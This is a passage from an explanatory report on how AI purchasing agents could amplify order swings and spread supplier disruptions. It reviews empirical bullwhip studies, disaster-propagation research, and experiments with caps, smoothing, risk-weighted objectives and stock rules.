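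Case studies also tend towards dramatic explanations, because investigators look for a single supplier or thin stock after a factory stops but rarely visit the many companies with the same arrangement whose factories kept running. The FDA's drug study partly avoids this problem because it includes drugs that stayed available. But its economists started with the shortages and then picked similar drugs for comparison, so the study can suggest which drugs are at greater risk but not how large that risk is.

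## Statistical studies of order swings and spreading disruptions

Studies of thousands of companies come closer than past shortages to showing how often low-cost purchasing goes wrong. Their data predate agents built on language models, so they show how much orders swing and how far disruptions spread when people and older software do the buying.

### How many companies amplify orders

*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variance of the goods flowing into each US industry with the variance of its sales. Wholesale industries had a bullwhip effect, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries.

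Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied companies instead of industries, using the quarterly accounts of more than 4,000 public US companies between 1974 and 2008. Accounts don't list orders, so Bray and Mendelson worked them out from the cost of goods sold and the change in inventory. If a company sells goods that cost it $100 million in a quarter and its inventory grows by $10 million, it must have bought or made goods worth $110 million.

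About 65 percent of the companies amplified demand. The average bullwhip ratio, which here compares a company's orders with its own sales, was about 1.16, and the median was 1.07. Companies varied a lot, and sectors did too:

| Sector | Average bullwhip ratio |
|---|---|
| Retail | 0.97 |
| Wholesale | 1.18 |
| Manufacturing | 1.20 |
| Mining and other extraction | 1.10 |

Electronics and instrument makers had ratios of about 1.3, while general merchandise stores had a ratio of 0.73. An agent that amplified orders would therefore worsen an existing problem in electronics but might create a new one in general merchandise stores.

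These ratios are much lower than those in the beer game. Three average companies in a row would multiply the variance by about 1.6, whereas Croson and Donohue's students multiplied it by 5.4 between the retailer and the factory.

Using sales to measure demand could have made the ratios too high, because sales stop when the shelf is empty and so can vary less than demand. But Bray and Mendelson found the most amplification when companies held the most stock, which is the opposite of what this error would produce.

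They also estimated how far ahead companies knew about the demand changes they amplified. Changes that companies learned about less than three months ahead caused 51 percent of the amplification. These late changes probably do suppliers the most harm, because they leave little time to adjust production. Better forecasts could help an agent with them, but 30 percent of the amplification came from changes that companies could already foresee more than nine months ahead.

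### Why the two studies disagree

Seasonality is part of the explanation. A toy maker knows Christmas is coming and can start building stock in the summer, so its production varies less than its sales. Cachon and colleagues found that 39 of the 75 industries they studied amplified swings in demand when seasonal changes were included, and 61 did when seasonal changes were removed. In Bray and Mendelson's data, removing seasonal changes raises the average ratio from 1.16 to 1.20.

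The rest comes mostly from adding companies together. Suppose an industry has 100 similar companies. Each company's demand has a seasonal part with a variance of 4 and a random part with a variance of 16. In its orders, each company cuts the seasonal variance to 2 and raises the random variance to 24.

| | Variance of demand | Variance of orders | Bullwhip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 4 + 16 = 20 | 2 + 24 = 26 | 1.3 |
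| All 100 together | 40,000 + 1,600 = 41,600 | 20,000 + 2,400 = 22,400 | 0.54 |

In an industry of 100 companies, seasonal changes happen to every company at the same time, so they add up in full and their total variance is 10,000 times that of a single company. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their total variance is only 100 times as large. The industry as a whole smooths demand even though every company in it amplifies demand.

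Bray and Mendelson showed the same thing with real data. As they combined companies into broader industries, the excess variance of orders fell from 15.8 percent of the variance of demand to 5.5 percent, then 1.2 percent, and finally −1.7 percent.

Both studies can therefore be right. A supplier with one customer has to cope with the swings in that company's orders, while a supplier that serves the whole industry mostly sees total orders, which vary less.

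Agents could remove this protection if they made the same mistakes at the same time. In the example, each company's orders have 8 units of variance that its demand doesn't. If these came from an error that all 100 companies' agents shared, the industry's ratio would rise from 0.54 to 2.4. Each company's ratio would still be 1.3, so a study of individual companies would find no change.

Quarterly totals can hide swings too. A factory that receives no orders one week and a double order the next can still have steady quarterly totals. Bray and Mendelson found little difference between monthly and quarterly figures, but they had no weekly data. *Masking the bullwhip effect in retail* used weekly orders and sales for individual products from a maker of packaged consumer goods. It found strong evidence that combining products, locations or periods hides the bullwhip effect.

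Company accounts also don't show whether one firm's order swings reach the next firm. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* linked 5,494 US buyers and suppliers and found an average bullwhip ratio of 1.90 between the two tiers. That is well above Bray and Mendelson's 1.16, though the samples and measures differ.

Bray and Mendelson found that average amplification was a third lower in 1995–2008 than in 1974–1994. They split the data at 1995 because computing became much cheaper around then, so the fall fits the hopeful view that better software steadies orders. However, supply chains changed in many other ways over those years, so the comparison can't show that software caused the fall.

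### Runs on a supermarket warehouse

Lee and colleagues described ration gaming in 1997, but the evidence for it was anecdotal for two decades. Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, note that earlier research on gaming at Cisco relied on a single executive's remark in a newspaper. They looked for ration gaming in a Chinese supermarket chain's daily records from 2011 to 2014, which covered 73 large stores and the Shanghai warehouse that supplied them.

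The warehouse filled orders first come, first served, and almost always in full or not at all. A store therefore gained nothing by asking for twice what it wanted, but it could gain by ordering before the warehouse ran out. Store staff could see the warehouse's stock on the ordering screen.

When the warehouse's stock of a product was in its lowest tenth, it filled only 36 percent of orders, compared with 95 percent at other times. The chance that a store would order that product on a given day rose from 9.6 to 12.8 percent. The chance rose in 60 of the 61 stores with enough data. The pattern remained when Bray and colleagues accounted for prices and for past and future sales, and it was strongest for the products that ran short most often. They compare this behaviour to a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they expect others to do so.

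Bray and colleagues estimated how much these runs added to order swings by modelling how the stores ordered, then simulating the chain with the warehouse's stock hidden from the stores. The runs raised the bullwhip effect by 6 to 19 percent, depending on the measure. These measures use standard deviations, so the increase in variance would be larger. The runs had the biggest effect on the stores' combined orders because every store reacted to the same low stock figure.

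Order batching caused most of the remaining swings. A store might sell one or two packs of milkshake a day but receive them 9 or 45 at a time. The standard deviation of a typical product's shipments was 4.6 times that of its sales, so the variance was about 21 times as large. Daily data on single products give a far higher figure than the quarterly accounts of whole companies.

The chain's ordering software probably didn't cause the runs. Every morning it recommended a quantity for each product regardless of the warehouse's stock, and staff changed about 10 percent of its recommendations. Two store managers said in interviews that their staff ordered in response to low warehouse stock, and that it would be negligent not to watch the warehouse's stock levels.

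An agent that could see the same screen and had to avoid empty shelves would have the same reason to order early. It could also check every product in every store each morning, which busy staff are unlikely to do. Replacing the staff with the old formula would have stopped the runs, but a more capable agent might have made them worse. The case also complicates the argument for sharing data, because although information about customer demand helps suppliers plan, information about scarce stock can prompt buyers to rush for it.

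### When a disaster hits a supplier

Order swings are expensive, but a missing part can stop production. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) measured how far production losses spread after 41 natural disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013. Each disaster lasted less than 30 days and did more than $1 billion of damage.

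Public companies in the United States must name any customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of their sales, so Barrot and Sauvagnat could see who supplied whom. They compared companies that had a supplier headquartered in a disaster area with companies that did not. They left out supplier-customer pairs headquartered within 300 miles of each other, to avoid counting direct damage to the customer.

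After a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with average growth of about 10 percent. The suppliers in the sample provided only about 2.5 percent of the customers' inputs by cost. An agent that ranked suppliers' importance by how much it spent with them would probably put most of these near the bottom.

The losses were significant only when the supplier was hard to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat used three measures of this: whether the supplier made specialised goods, spent heavily on research or held many patents. In Elliott and colleagues' network model, the danger also comes from custom parts rather than standard goods. Companies had no such losses when disasters hit firms that supplied them only in other years, so a general fall in demand is unlikely to explain the result.

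Other suppliers lost business too. If a carmaker can't get a gearbox, it also stops buying seats. A seat maker with reliable suppliers can still lose sales because its customer relied on a single source for gearboxes.

For every dollar of sales the suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. Part of that $2.40 would have paid for inputs the customers no longer needed, so the loss to the economy was smaller than the two figures suggest. Still, much of the harm fell on other firms, so the suppliers' own losses were well below the total.

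The customer's average yearly loss looks small. Its sales growth was clearly lower from the third to the fifth quarter after the disaster, and the shortfall adds up to roughly 2 percent of a year's sales. The chance that a disaster hit at least one of its known suppliers was 1.4 percent per quarter. A company with $1 billion in sales would therefore lose about $20 million when a disaster hit a supplier, but only about $1 million a year on average. This estimate leaves out fires, strikes and suppliers too small to appear in the data, but it suggests why an agent that minimises expected cost might spend little on protection.

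The suppliers' sales growth fell in the first quarter after the disaster, but their customers' sales growth didn't clearly fall until the third. Customers may have been using up stock in the meantime, in which case companies with less stock would have suffered sooner. Long production times could also explain the delay.

### Losses beyond direct customers

The earthquake and tsunami that struck north-east Japan in March 2011 allowed researchers to follow losses further. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used records from a credit-reporting agency that covered about half of all Japanese firms, including small ones, and named their suppliers and customers. They compared sales growth in the following year among firms at different distances from the disaster area along the supply chain:

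| Connection to firms in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Customers | 3.8 |
| Customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Suppliers | 3.1 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

Firms in the disaster area grew 3.3 percentage points less than firms elsewhere, so a customer hundreds of kilometres away could lose about as much growth as a typical firm near the coast. The effects in the table may be underestimates, because Carvalho and colleagues measured them against firms with more distant connections, which probably lost some sales too.

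The second row of the table gives an idea of how much an agent could miss by checking only its direct suppliers.

The four worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5 percent of Japan's output. Using a model of the whole economy, Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the model gives a reduction of 0.21 points, so these links account for more than half of the estimated reduction. This estimate depends more on assumptions than the figures in the table do, especially assumptions about how easily firms can replace one input with another.

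Barrot and Sauvagnat's results for American firms fit a model in which inputs from different suppliers are very hard to substitute, while Carvalho and colleagues estimate that Japanese firms could substitute them to some extent. Time might explain the difference, because the American data are quarterly and the Japanese data are yearly, and a firm that can't replace a part within three months may manage it within twelve. If so, agents that find replacements faster could reduce losses from disruptions, provided that replacements exist.

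The Japanese records show who bought from whom, but not how much. A firm that bought all its steel from one damaged mill looks the same in them as a firm that bought a tenth of it there, so they can't show how much a second supplier would have helped. They also don't include stock levels or which firms used software to do their buying, so they can't show whether agents make losses spread further.

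### Finding the firms that matter most

Records like these can also help identify firms whose failure would do unusual damage. The average Japanese firm in the data had 5.6 customers, but the 100 firms with the most customers had more than 5,000 each. If agents sent more orders to the same popular suppliers, that gap would widen.

A supplier's customer count alone is a poor measure of the danger it poses, though. A valve maker with three customers may be harder to replace than a stationery wholesaler with 5,000. Barrot and Sauvagnat's results suggest looking first for suppliers of specialised parts, even if buyers spend little on those parts.

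Location also matters. Carvalho and colleagues used their model to forecast the effect of a major earthquake in Tokai, a centre of Japanese manufacturing. They estimated that, over 30 years, Japan had a more than 50 percent chance of losing 0.48 percentage points of growth and a more than 10 percent chance of losing up to 2.17 points, more than four times the 2011 loss. An agent that compared suppliers only on price and past deliveries would have no reason to avoid relying on several in Tokai.

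## Tests of objectives and limits that steady orders

Long and colleagues tested beer-game agents that could cost about twice as much as usual in a bad run. They tried to make the agents steadier by retraining the model, capping its spending, rewording its goal and giving it more information, and found that retraining helped most.

### Training on simulated games

They retrained Qwen-3 4B, a small model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own decisions. Each round of training has four steps:

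1. The model plays a group of simulated games, filling all four roles. Its answers are partly random, so the games differ.
2. A program adds up the stock and backlog costs that follow each order.
3. The program compares each order with the orders that the same tier placed in the same week of the other games.
4. It adjusts the model so that orders followed by lower costs than average become more likely, and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much at once.

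Suppose that in week 10 of four games the distributor orders 4, 8, 12 and 20 cases, and its costs from then on are $200, $160, $240 and $400. An order's score is the average cost ($250) minus its own cost, divided by the standard deviation (about $91). The four scores are 0.5, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.6, so the order of 8 gains the most probability and the order of 20 becomes less likely. A single comparison can mislead because the distributor that ordered 8 may just have had neighbours that ordered more steadily, but this luck should average out over many games.

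Customers in the training games wanted random amounts, averaging between 5 and 20 cases a week. Long and colleagues then tested the model on the usual beer-game pattern, with 30 games of 25 weeks:

| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Untrained, with a spending cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
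| Trained as one shared model | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The trained agents' worst run cost less than the untrained agents' average. They also hadn't memorised the test, since average demand never jumped partway through a training game the way it did in the test.

But no supplier broke down in training or in the test. Training only on such games doesn't teach a model to hold stock for a port closure. In the typhoon experiment, the chains with the lowest everyday costs lost the most when the port closed, so the trained agents might be steadier from day to day but more exposed to a shock.

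### Whose costs, and whose experience?

Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the four tiers, using only that tier's costs. These models incurred higher costs on average than the untrained model and still placed extreme orders late in the games.

The successful shared model also learned from local costs, so the experiment doesn't show that minimising local cost makes a chain unstable. Long and colleagues tried four ways of scoring the model's orders, using either the whole chain's costs or the ordering tier's own, and counting either the whole game or only the weeks after the order. The best results, including the $952, came from scoring each order by that tier's own costs in the weeks after it. The clearest difference between success and failure is therefore that the successful setup trained a single model on all four tiers' experience.

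Long and colleagues argue that this pooling teaches the model how one tier's orders affect the others. Two simpler differences could also explain the result. The shared model learned from four times as many decisions per game, and four models that train at the same time must each adapt to neighbours that keep changing. Training separate models on the whole chain's costs would help settle the question, but Long and colleagues don't report such a test.

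Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026), in *Sharing is caring*, changed the objective more directly. They separately trained a factory agent and a retailer agent, using small neural networks instead of language models. In one version, each agent's objective was its own profit; in the other, the objective also included a penalty for its partner's stockouts. When the agents did not communicate, adding the penalty raised their combined score, which excludes the penalty itself, from −52 to 8 under low demand but reduced it from 1,323 to 1,262 under high demand. The penalty may not have helped under high demand because there was little room to choose a different strategy.

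### Caps on spending and orders

A spending cap needs no training, so a company can use one even with a model it cannot alter. In the 25-week games, Long and colleagues limited spending to twice total customer demand, which cut the untrained Qwen model's average cost by 22 percent and the cost of its worst run by 45 percent. In 20-week games, a cap saved Qwen only 3 percent, lowering the average from $728 to $708. The saving may have been smaller because over-ordering has less time to raise costs in a shorter game, but the caps may also have differed, and the appendix names a different Qwen model for the shorter games. The 20-week saving was larger for models that had performed worse, at 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. Adding a cap to the trained model brought little further benefit.

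The experimenters set these caps knowing future demand, which a company would not know. Customers buy 184 cases in the 25-week game, so a cap of twice that allows each agent 368. A manager who applied the same rule after seeing only the first four weeks, when demand was four cases a week, would have set the cap at 200, leaving just 16 cases to rebuild stock after demand doubled.

A cap on daily orders can also block a useful order while allowing excessive ones. In Joo and colleagues' simulation, the importer's best response before the typhoon was to order about 3 extra units immediately. Suppose a company caps daily orders at 8 units, twice average demand. The importer normally reorders what it has just sold, so adding 3 units would break the cap whenever it had sold 6 or more, which happens about one day in three. Opus 5.5's importer ordered far too much, but it spread about 15 extra units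 over five days, so its orders averaged roughly 7 units a day including normal orders, just under the cap.

Amar's simulated chain limited each order to 60 units, about five times normal demand, and barred companies from spending more cash than they had. These limits blocked at most 7 of each model's 288 decisions, and order swings still grew upstream. An agent that alternates between ordering nothing and ordering 24 units never reaches the 60-unit limit. After the fire, however, that limit blocked the order-up-to rule's catch-up orders about four times per game.

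The effect of a guardrail also depends on what it does with an order it blocks. If an agent tries to order 70 units, cutting the order to 60 slows the recovery a little, while rejecting it means the company gets nothing from that order. Sending the request to a person is safer than either, provided someone answers in time for the order to help.

A limit based on stock would interfere less with recovery, because an agent that has run out could still place a large order. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such limit, which blocks new orders once inventory passes a threshold. The limit should count goods on order as well as goods on the shelf, or an agent with an empty shelf and 100 cases on the way could order another 100. It must also leave room to build stock before a storm.

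### Closing only part of the gap

Order smoothing makes all orders steadier, while caps limit only the largest ones. Each period, the buyer orders average demand plus a fraction β of any remaining gap to its target, whereas an order-up-to policy closes the whole gap.

Suppose a shop sells 100 units a day on average but sells 140 one day. Under the order-up-to policy it orders 140, then goes back to 100. With β at 0.5, it orders 120, then 110, then 105, and so on. The supplier still receives orders for the 40 extra units, but over several days.

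If demand is independent from day to day and the forecast stays fixed, one extra unit sold raises the next orders by β, β(1 − β), β(1 − β)² and so on. The variance of orders is the variance of demand times the sum of the squares of these numbers, so

variance of orders ÷ variance of demand = β ÷ (2 − β)

At β = 0.5, the ratio is one third. The shop pays for this with extra stock, because it takes longer to replace what it sold. The table shows how much more safety stock it needs to keep the same chance of a shortage, assuming a four-day lead time, a reliable supplier and roughly bell-shaped demand:

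| Share of the gap closed each day (β) | Order variance ÷ demand variance | Extra safety stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 1/9 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1/19 | 44% |

Cutting order variance by two thirds requires only 4 percent more safety stock, but making orders very steady requires much more. The buyer pays for the extra stock, so it has even less reason to smooth its orders for the supplier's benefit.

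Smoothing also reduces the effect of an agent's random errors. In Long and colleagues' mathematical model, a random error in the stock target with a variance of 1 adds 2 to the variance of orders without smoothing, but only one third with β at 0.5. A company could apply the smoothing in a separate program that adjusts the agent's orders. If average demand is 8 cases and the agent asks for 20, the program would order 14, halfway between the two. Nobody seems to have tested this with language-model agents.

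Smoothing handles lasting changes in demand poorly. Suppose sales rise from 4 units a day to 8 and the forecast stays at 4. With β at 0.2, the buyer's inventory position after each order settles 16 units below the target. Updating the forecast fixes this shortfall but brings back some of the amplification.

Smoothing also slows emergency orders. Suppose an importer raises its target by 6 units when only two more daily orders can arrive before the port closes. If each order covers 26 percent of the remaining gap, only about 2.7 of those units arrive in time. Joo and colleagues found that a human-like rule with this slow adjustment needed a larger buffer to perform best than the order-up-to rule did. A larger buffer can therefore compensate for the delay, but only if whoever sets the target knows about it.

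### Rewording the goal

Long and colleagues replaced the instruction to minimise total costs with one to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs. This cut costs by 44 percent for GPT-4o mini and 33 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. Among more advanced models, their table shows that average costs fell by 15 percent for Llama 4 Maverick but rose by 22 percent for GPT-5 mini and 70 percent for Qwen, although they describe the effect on these models as negligible.

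The two instructions mean much the same to a person. A company that rewords its agent's goal should therefore test the new version as carefully as a new model. The original instruction to minimise "your total supply chain costs" is also ambiguous, because the phrase could mean each agent's own costs or those of the whole chain.

### Sharing information

When every agent could see what customers had bought that week, costs fell by 7 percent for Qwen, 18 percent for GPT-5 mini, 25 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and 38 percent for GPT-4o mini. These savings are much larger than the roughly 2 percent in the theoretical models, probably because firms in those models already order sensibly.

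Sharing customer demand and setting a budget have partly overlapping effects. GPT-5 mini's agents averaged $1,608 with a budget alone and $1,596 when they also saw customer demand.

Giving the models more data didn't always help. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility brought GPT-4o mini's saving to 69 percent, but the stronger models did worse than when they saw only the current week's demand. Long and colleagues suggest that the extra data distracted them. They also report that information about stock and goods on order helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. They give no figures for this or for how much worse the stronger models did.

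Jiang and colleagues got better results from sharing stock data. They showed each agent the stock and backlogs of the other tiers, and the typical variance of orders fell for all four models:

| Model in all four roles | Median order variance, no sharing | Median order variance, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |

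Customer demand has a variance of about 6.7 in this game, so even with sharing, the typical agent's orders varied more than demand. Sharing also stopped a single stronger agent from raising the chain's total cost while cutting its own. The total was lowest with shared data and a stronger model at every tier. *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract by the same team, reports the same figures, so it adds no independent support.

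The two teams used different models and shared different data, which may explain why their results disagree. Both games had only one company per tier, so buyers didn't compete and couldn't produce the rush seen in the Chinese supermarket chain, where stores that could see the warehouse running low hurried to order first. Showing spare capacity did help in the simulated freight market, where buyers could go to another carrier.

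Shared data may also be false. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the factory could report its true stock, report a random number or say nothing. When demand was high, it earned slightly more by reporting random numbers than by telling the truth (1,711 compared with 1,693). When demand was low and each agent was penalised for its partner's shortages, honesty gave the best combined score. But compared with silence, it raised the factory's score from 5 to 110 and lowered the retailer's from 3 to −88. The retailer would have had good reason to prefer that the factory say nothing, unless the factory gave it part of the gain.

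### Letting agents negotiate orders

Neighbouring companies could agree on each order as well as exchange data. *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a chain of three companies run by Google's Gemini 1.5 models. A formula suggested an order to each of two neighbours. Their agents then exchanged messages for three rounds and settled on a quantity, with the two suggestions as the limits for bargaining.

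With the smaller model, sharing information cut costs by 93 percent compared with agents working alone. Negotiating cut them by another 51 percent compared with sharing information and using the formula. Negotiating also reduced the bullwhip effect, by 33 percent with the smaller model and 66 percent with the larger one. These percentages are large partly because the agents working alone did badly. With the smaller model, their costs were higher than those of a simple restocking rule.

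The agents usually order the midpoint between their two figures, which may explain much of the improvement. If one formula suggests 30 units and the other 10, they order 20, so the order moves only halfway towards the higher figure. This is close to smoothing with β at 0.5, and a company could get a similar effect without any conversation between agents.

Real companies would also choose their own opening figures. A buyer that expects to meet in the middle has a reason to ask for 50 when it needs 30, much as buyers inflate their orders when goods are scarce. The experiment largely prevented this by taking the range from formulas. It also capped every order at 100 units and made the models' answers almost deterministic, so it provides little evidence about rare, extreme runs. Jannelli and colleagues conclude that people still need to supervise such agents.

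### Who would hold the data?

Long and colleagues recommend shared training for companies that have cost data from the whole chain. A retailer that owns its warehouses already has this data for the tiers it owns, but independent firms have good reasons not to share theirs. A customer that knew a supplier's costs could use them to demand a lower price, and a supplier that serves two competitors could reveal one's plans to the other. A software vendor could hold the data for everyone, but the firms would have to trust it not to favour its largest client.

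Sharing may not need to include every firm. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), sharing among only some companies brought benefits comparable to full sharing.

Training may need less private data than Long and colleagues suggest. Their model learned entirely from simulated games, in which the program has every tier's costs. A vendor could train a model this way without seeing any of the companies' accounts, then sell it to all of them. The vendor would need real data mainly to match the simulation to features of a particular chain, such as its lead times and the cost of a shortage.

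Each firm would still have to choose that model over one that better served its own interests. Long and colleagues always put the trained model in all four roles, so it is unclear how well it would work alongside a human buyer or another vendor's agent, or whether one firm could gain by switching to a model that favoured it over the others.

Selling the same model to every buyer also carries a risk that a four-player game can't show. Random differences between the buyers' orders would probably shrink, but all the buyers would make any mistake that remained, so their errors wouldn't cancel out at their shared supplier.

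## Objectives and constraints that keep backup suppliers and stock

The training that steadied the beer-game agents gave them no incentive to prepare for a supplier's failure. A company can create that incentive by including rare losses in the costs the agent minimises. It can also set limits that apply regardless of what the agent calculates, such as a minimum stock or a maximum share for any supplier. None of the agent experiments described so far imposed rules of this kind, so the evidence comes from theory, two carmakers and European law.

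### Putting a price on the worst years

Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent of years. The manufacturer that saves $300,000 a year by dropping its second supplier then has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $20 million. In the worst five years out of a hundred, it loses $20 million once and nothing in the other four, so its conditional value at risk is $4 million.

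The company can tell its agent to minimise

expected cost + w × average disruption loss in the worst 5 percent of years

where w is a weight that the company chooses. With w at one tenth, relying on a single supplier carries an expected loss of $200,000 plus a charge of $400,000. The total of $600,000 is twice what the backup costs, so the agent keeps it. On average, the company pays $100,000 a year more than it would with an agent that minimised expected cost alone.

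An agent told to keep the similar-sounding "value at risk" low would instead drop the backup. Value at risk is the loss that the company exceeds in only 5 percent of years, which is zero here because failures are rarer than that.

In this example, the extra term does something quite simple. As long as the chance of failure is below 5 percent, a weight of one tenth has the same effect as counting every dollar of disruption loss three times. The choice of weight and of what counts as a bad year therefore decides how likely a failure must be before the agent pays for protection:

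| Years counted as the worst | Weight (w) | Lowest yearly chance of failure at which the agent keeps the backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.5% |
| Worst 5% | 0.05 | 0.75% |
| Worst 5% | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Worst 1% | 0.1 | 0.14% |

With the weight in the second row, the agent makes the same choice as it would if it also counted the $20 million the company's customers would lose. A company that knows its customers' losses could add them to the objective instead, which would be easier to explain to a finance department than a weight of 0.05.

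*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) shows how to minimise this measure with standard optimisation methods. The harder part is setting the probability of failure, which someone has to guess. A company's own records will probably contain no failures, in which case the estimated loss in the worst years is zero, whatever weight it is given. Somebody therefore has to add failures to the agent's data or its training simulation. Even then, if the chance of failure is 1 percent a year, only about ten of every thousand simulated years would contain one, so the agent would need to train on many simulated years to learn from them.

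A language model also won't necessarily calculate an average over the worst years when its instructions mention one. Since rewording the goal changed the beer-game agents' costs so much, it would probably be safer for a conventional program to calculate each option's cost, including the charge for bad years, and pass the results to the agent.

### Stock or a second supplier

Whether stock or a second supplier is the cheaper protection depends mostly on how long disruptions last. *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies for Managing Supply Chain Disruption Risks* (Tomlin, 2006) models a firm that can buy from a cheap, unreliable supplier and an expensive, reliable one. In the model, for the same overall share of time that the unreliable supplier is down, rare and long disruptions favour the reliable supplier, while frequent and short ones favour stock.

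The manufacturer buys about $192,000 of the component a week, so at a holding cost of 10 percent a year, each week of stock costs about $19,000 a year. Suppose one supplier stops for a week every year and another stops for 26 weeks every 25 years, so that both work about 98 percent of the time. A week of stock covers the first supplier's stoppages for about $19,000 a year. Covering the second supplier's would take 26 weeks of stock, which costs about $500,000 a year, while a backup supplier costs $300,000. Stock costs less than a backup only if stoppages are shorter than about 16 weeks, or about 8 weeks if the holding cost is 20 percent a year.

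Some protection costs less than the expected loss it prevents. If the $20 million loss came from an eight-week stoppage, eight weeks of stock would prevent it for about $154,000 a year, less than the expected loss of $200,000. An agent that minimised only expected cost should hold that stock, provided its model included the stoppage.

Tomlin also found that the cheapest plan often includes a reliable supplier that can raise its output at short notice, so the firm can buy from it mainly during disruptions. Without that flexibility, and if the unreliable supplier has unlimited capacity, a firm that cares only about average cost does best with a single strategy: holding stock, buying only from the reliable supplier, or accepting the risk. A firm that dislikes large losses may do better to combine stock with a second supplier. Changing an agent's objective can therefore change both the kind and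 amount of protection it buys.

An agent that learned from a short record would probably rely too much on stock. Five years of data are likely to include several one-week stoppages but not the 26-week one, so the second supplier would look unnecessary. Tomlin's model assumes that the firm knows how often and for how long one supplier fails, and that the more expensive one never fails. A real agent could not be certain about either supplier.

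### Surviving until the supplier recovers

A company can avoid estimating the probabilities of rare stoppages by comparing two lengths of time. The time to recover is how long a supplier's site would need to return to full production after a complete stoppage. The time to survive is how long the company could keep meeting demand without that site. If the time to survive is longer than the time to recover, the company loses no sales from the stoppage, however likely it was.

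Suppose a supplier would need eight weeks to recover. The buyer has three weeks of stock and a backup that can provide half of what it needs, starting after one week. After the first week, the buyer has two weeks of stock left and uses half a week of it each week, so it lasts another four weeks, or five in total. To last all eight, it needs either 4.5 weeks of stock at the start or a backup that can provide about 71 percent of its needs. An agent could be allowed to choose whichever is cheaper, so it could still save money while following the rule.

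Simchi-Levi, who also worked on the beer-game agents, applied this approach at Ford. *From Superstorms to Factory Fires* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and Wei, 2014) and a longer technical paper, *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2015), describe the method. For each supplier site, a program simulates losing the site for as long as it would take to recover, finds the use of the remaining stock and capacity that loses the least profit, and records that loss.

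In a model of Ford's supply chain, about 61 percent of supplier sites could fail without affecting Ford's profits, while failures at about 2 percent would do serious damage. Ford spent little at some of the most damaging sites, which fits Barrot and Sauvagnat's results. The model also suggests that protection may be affordable, because a company would have to protect itself against failures at only a small share of its suppliers. But the results don't come from observed failures, so they depend on how well Ford knew its suppliers' recovery times.

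Those recovery times usually come from the suppliers, who have a reason to be optimistic. A company can reduce this problem by first calculating its time to survive. If it can last 20 weeks without a supplier, it hardly matters whether recovery would take four weeks or ten, so its staff can concentrate on checking the few suppliers whose loss would stop the company within days.

The rule ignores probability, which is also a weakness. It treats a plant on a fault line the same as one that has run safely for 50 years, and it can require expensive protection against a stoppage that will almost certainly never happen. I would use the rule to find suppliers whose stoppage would do serious harm, then roughly estimate how likely each stoppage is to decide how much to spend on protection.

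### Toyota's months of chips

After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, Toyota turned a similar idea into a fixed stock requirement. According to Reuters' *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* (2021), it asked suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, depending on how long new ones took to arrive. To pay for the stock, Toyota gave back part of the price cuts it normally demands from suppliers every year.

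In early 2021, a chip shortage forced Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford and Honda to cut production, while Toyota expected no major disruption. But in August, Toyota announced it would build about 40 percent fewer vehicles in September than planned. COVID-19 outbreaks had closed parts factories in South-East Asia, and chips were still scarce.

Stock lasts much longer in a partial shortage than in a complete one. With four months of stock, a carmaker that still receives 80 percent of the chips it needs can maintain full production for 20 months. If deliveries fall to 60 percent, the stock lasts ten months, and if they stop, it lasts four. A four-month requirement can therefore look generous at the start of a shortage and inadequate once deliveries worsen. A stock of chips also can't keep production going if another part runs out.

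Toyota's good start is evidence for the rule, but one company's experience can't show how much of that start was due to stock. Toyota also had unusually close relationships with its suppliers, as the recovery from the Aisin fire showed, and these may have helped it get chips that other companies could not.

The cost can be modest if a company applies the rule selectively. Suppose a car contains $300 worth of chips. A four-month stock is worth $100 for each car the company builds in a year, and at an annual holding cost of 10 percent, it adds $10 to the cost of a car. The rule makes most sense for parts that take months to replace and don't spoil or go out of date. A four-month stock of seats would need enormous warehouses, and some medicines may expire before anyone uses that much.

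A company that turned this rule into a guardrail would have to decide when the agent may use the stock. If the program never lets stock fall below four months' supply, the factory could stop even though the goods it needs are in its warehouse. The limit needs an emergency exception, and preferably a schedule for rebuilding the stock slowly afterwards. If the agent had to restore all four months' supply at once, it would place its largest orders while the goods were still scarce.

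### Limits on any one supplier's share

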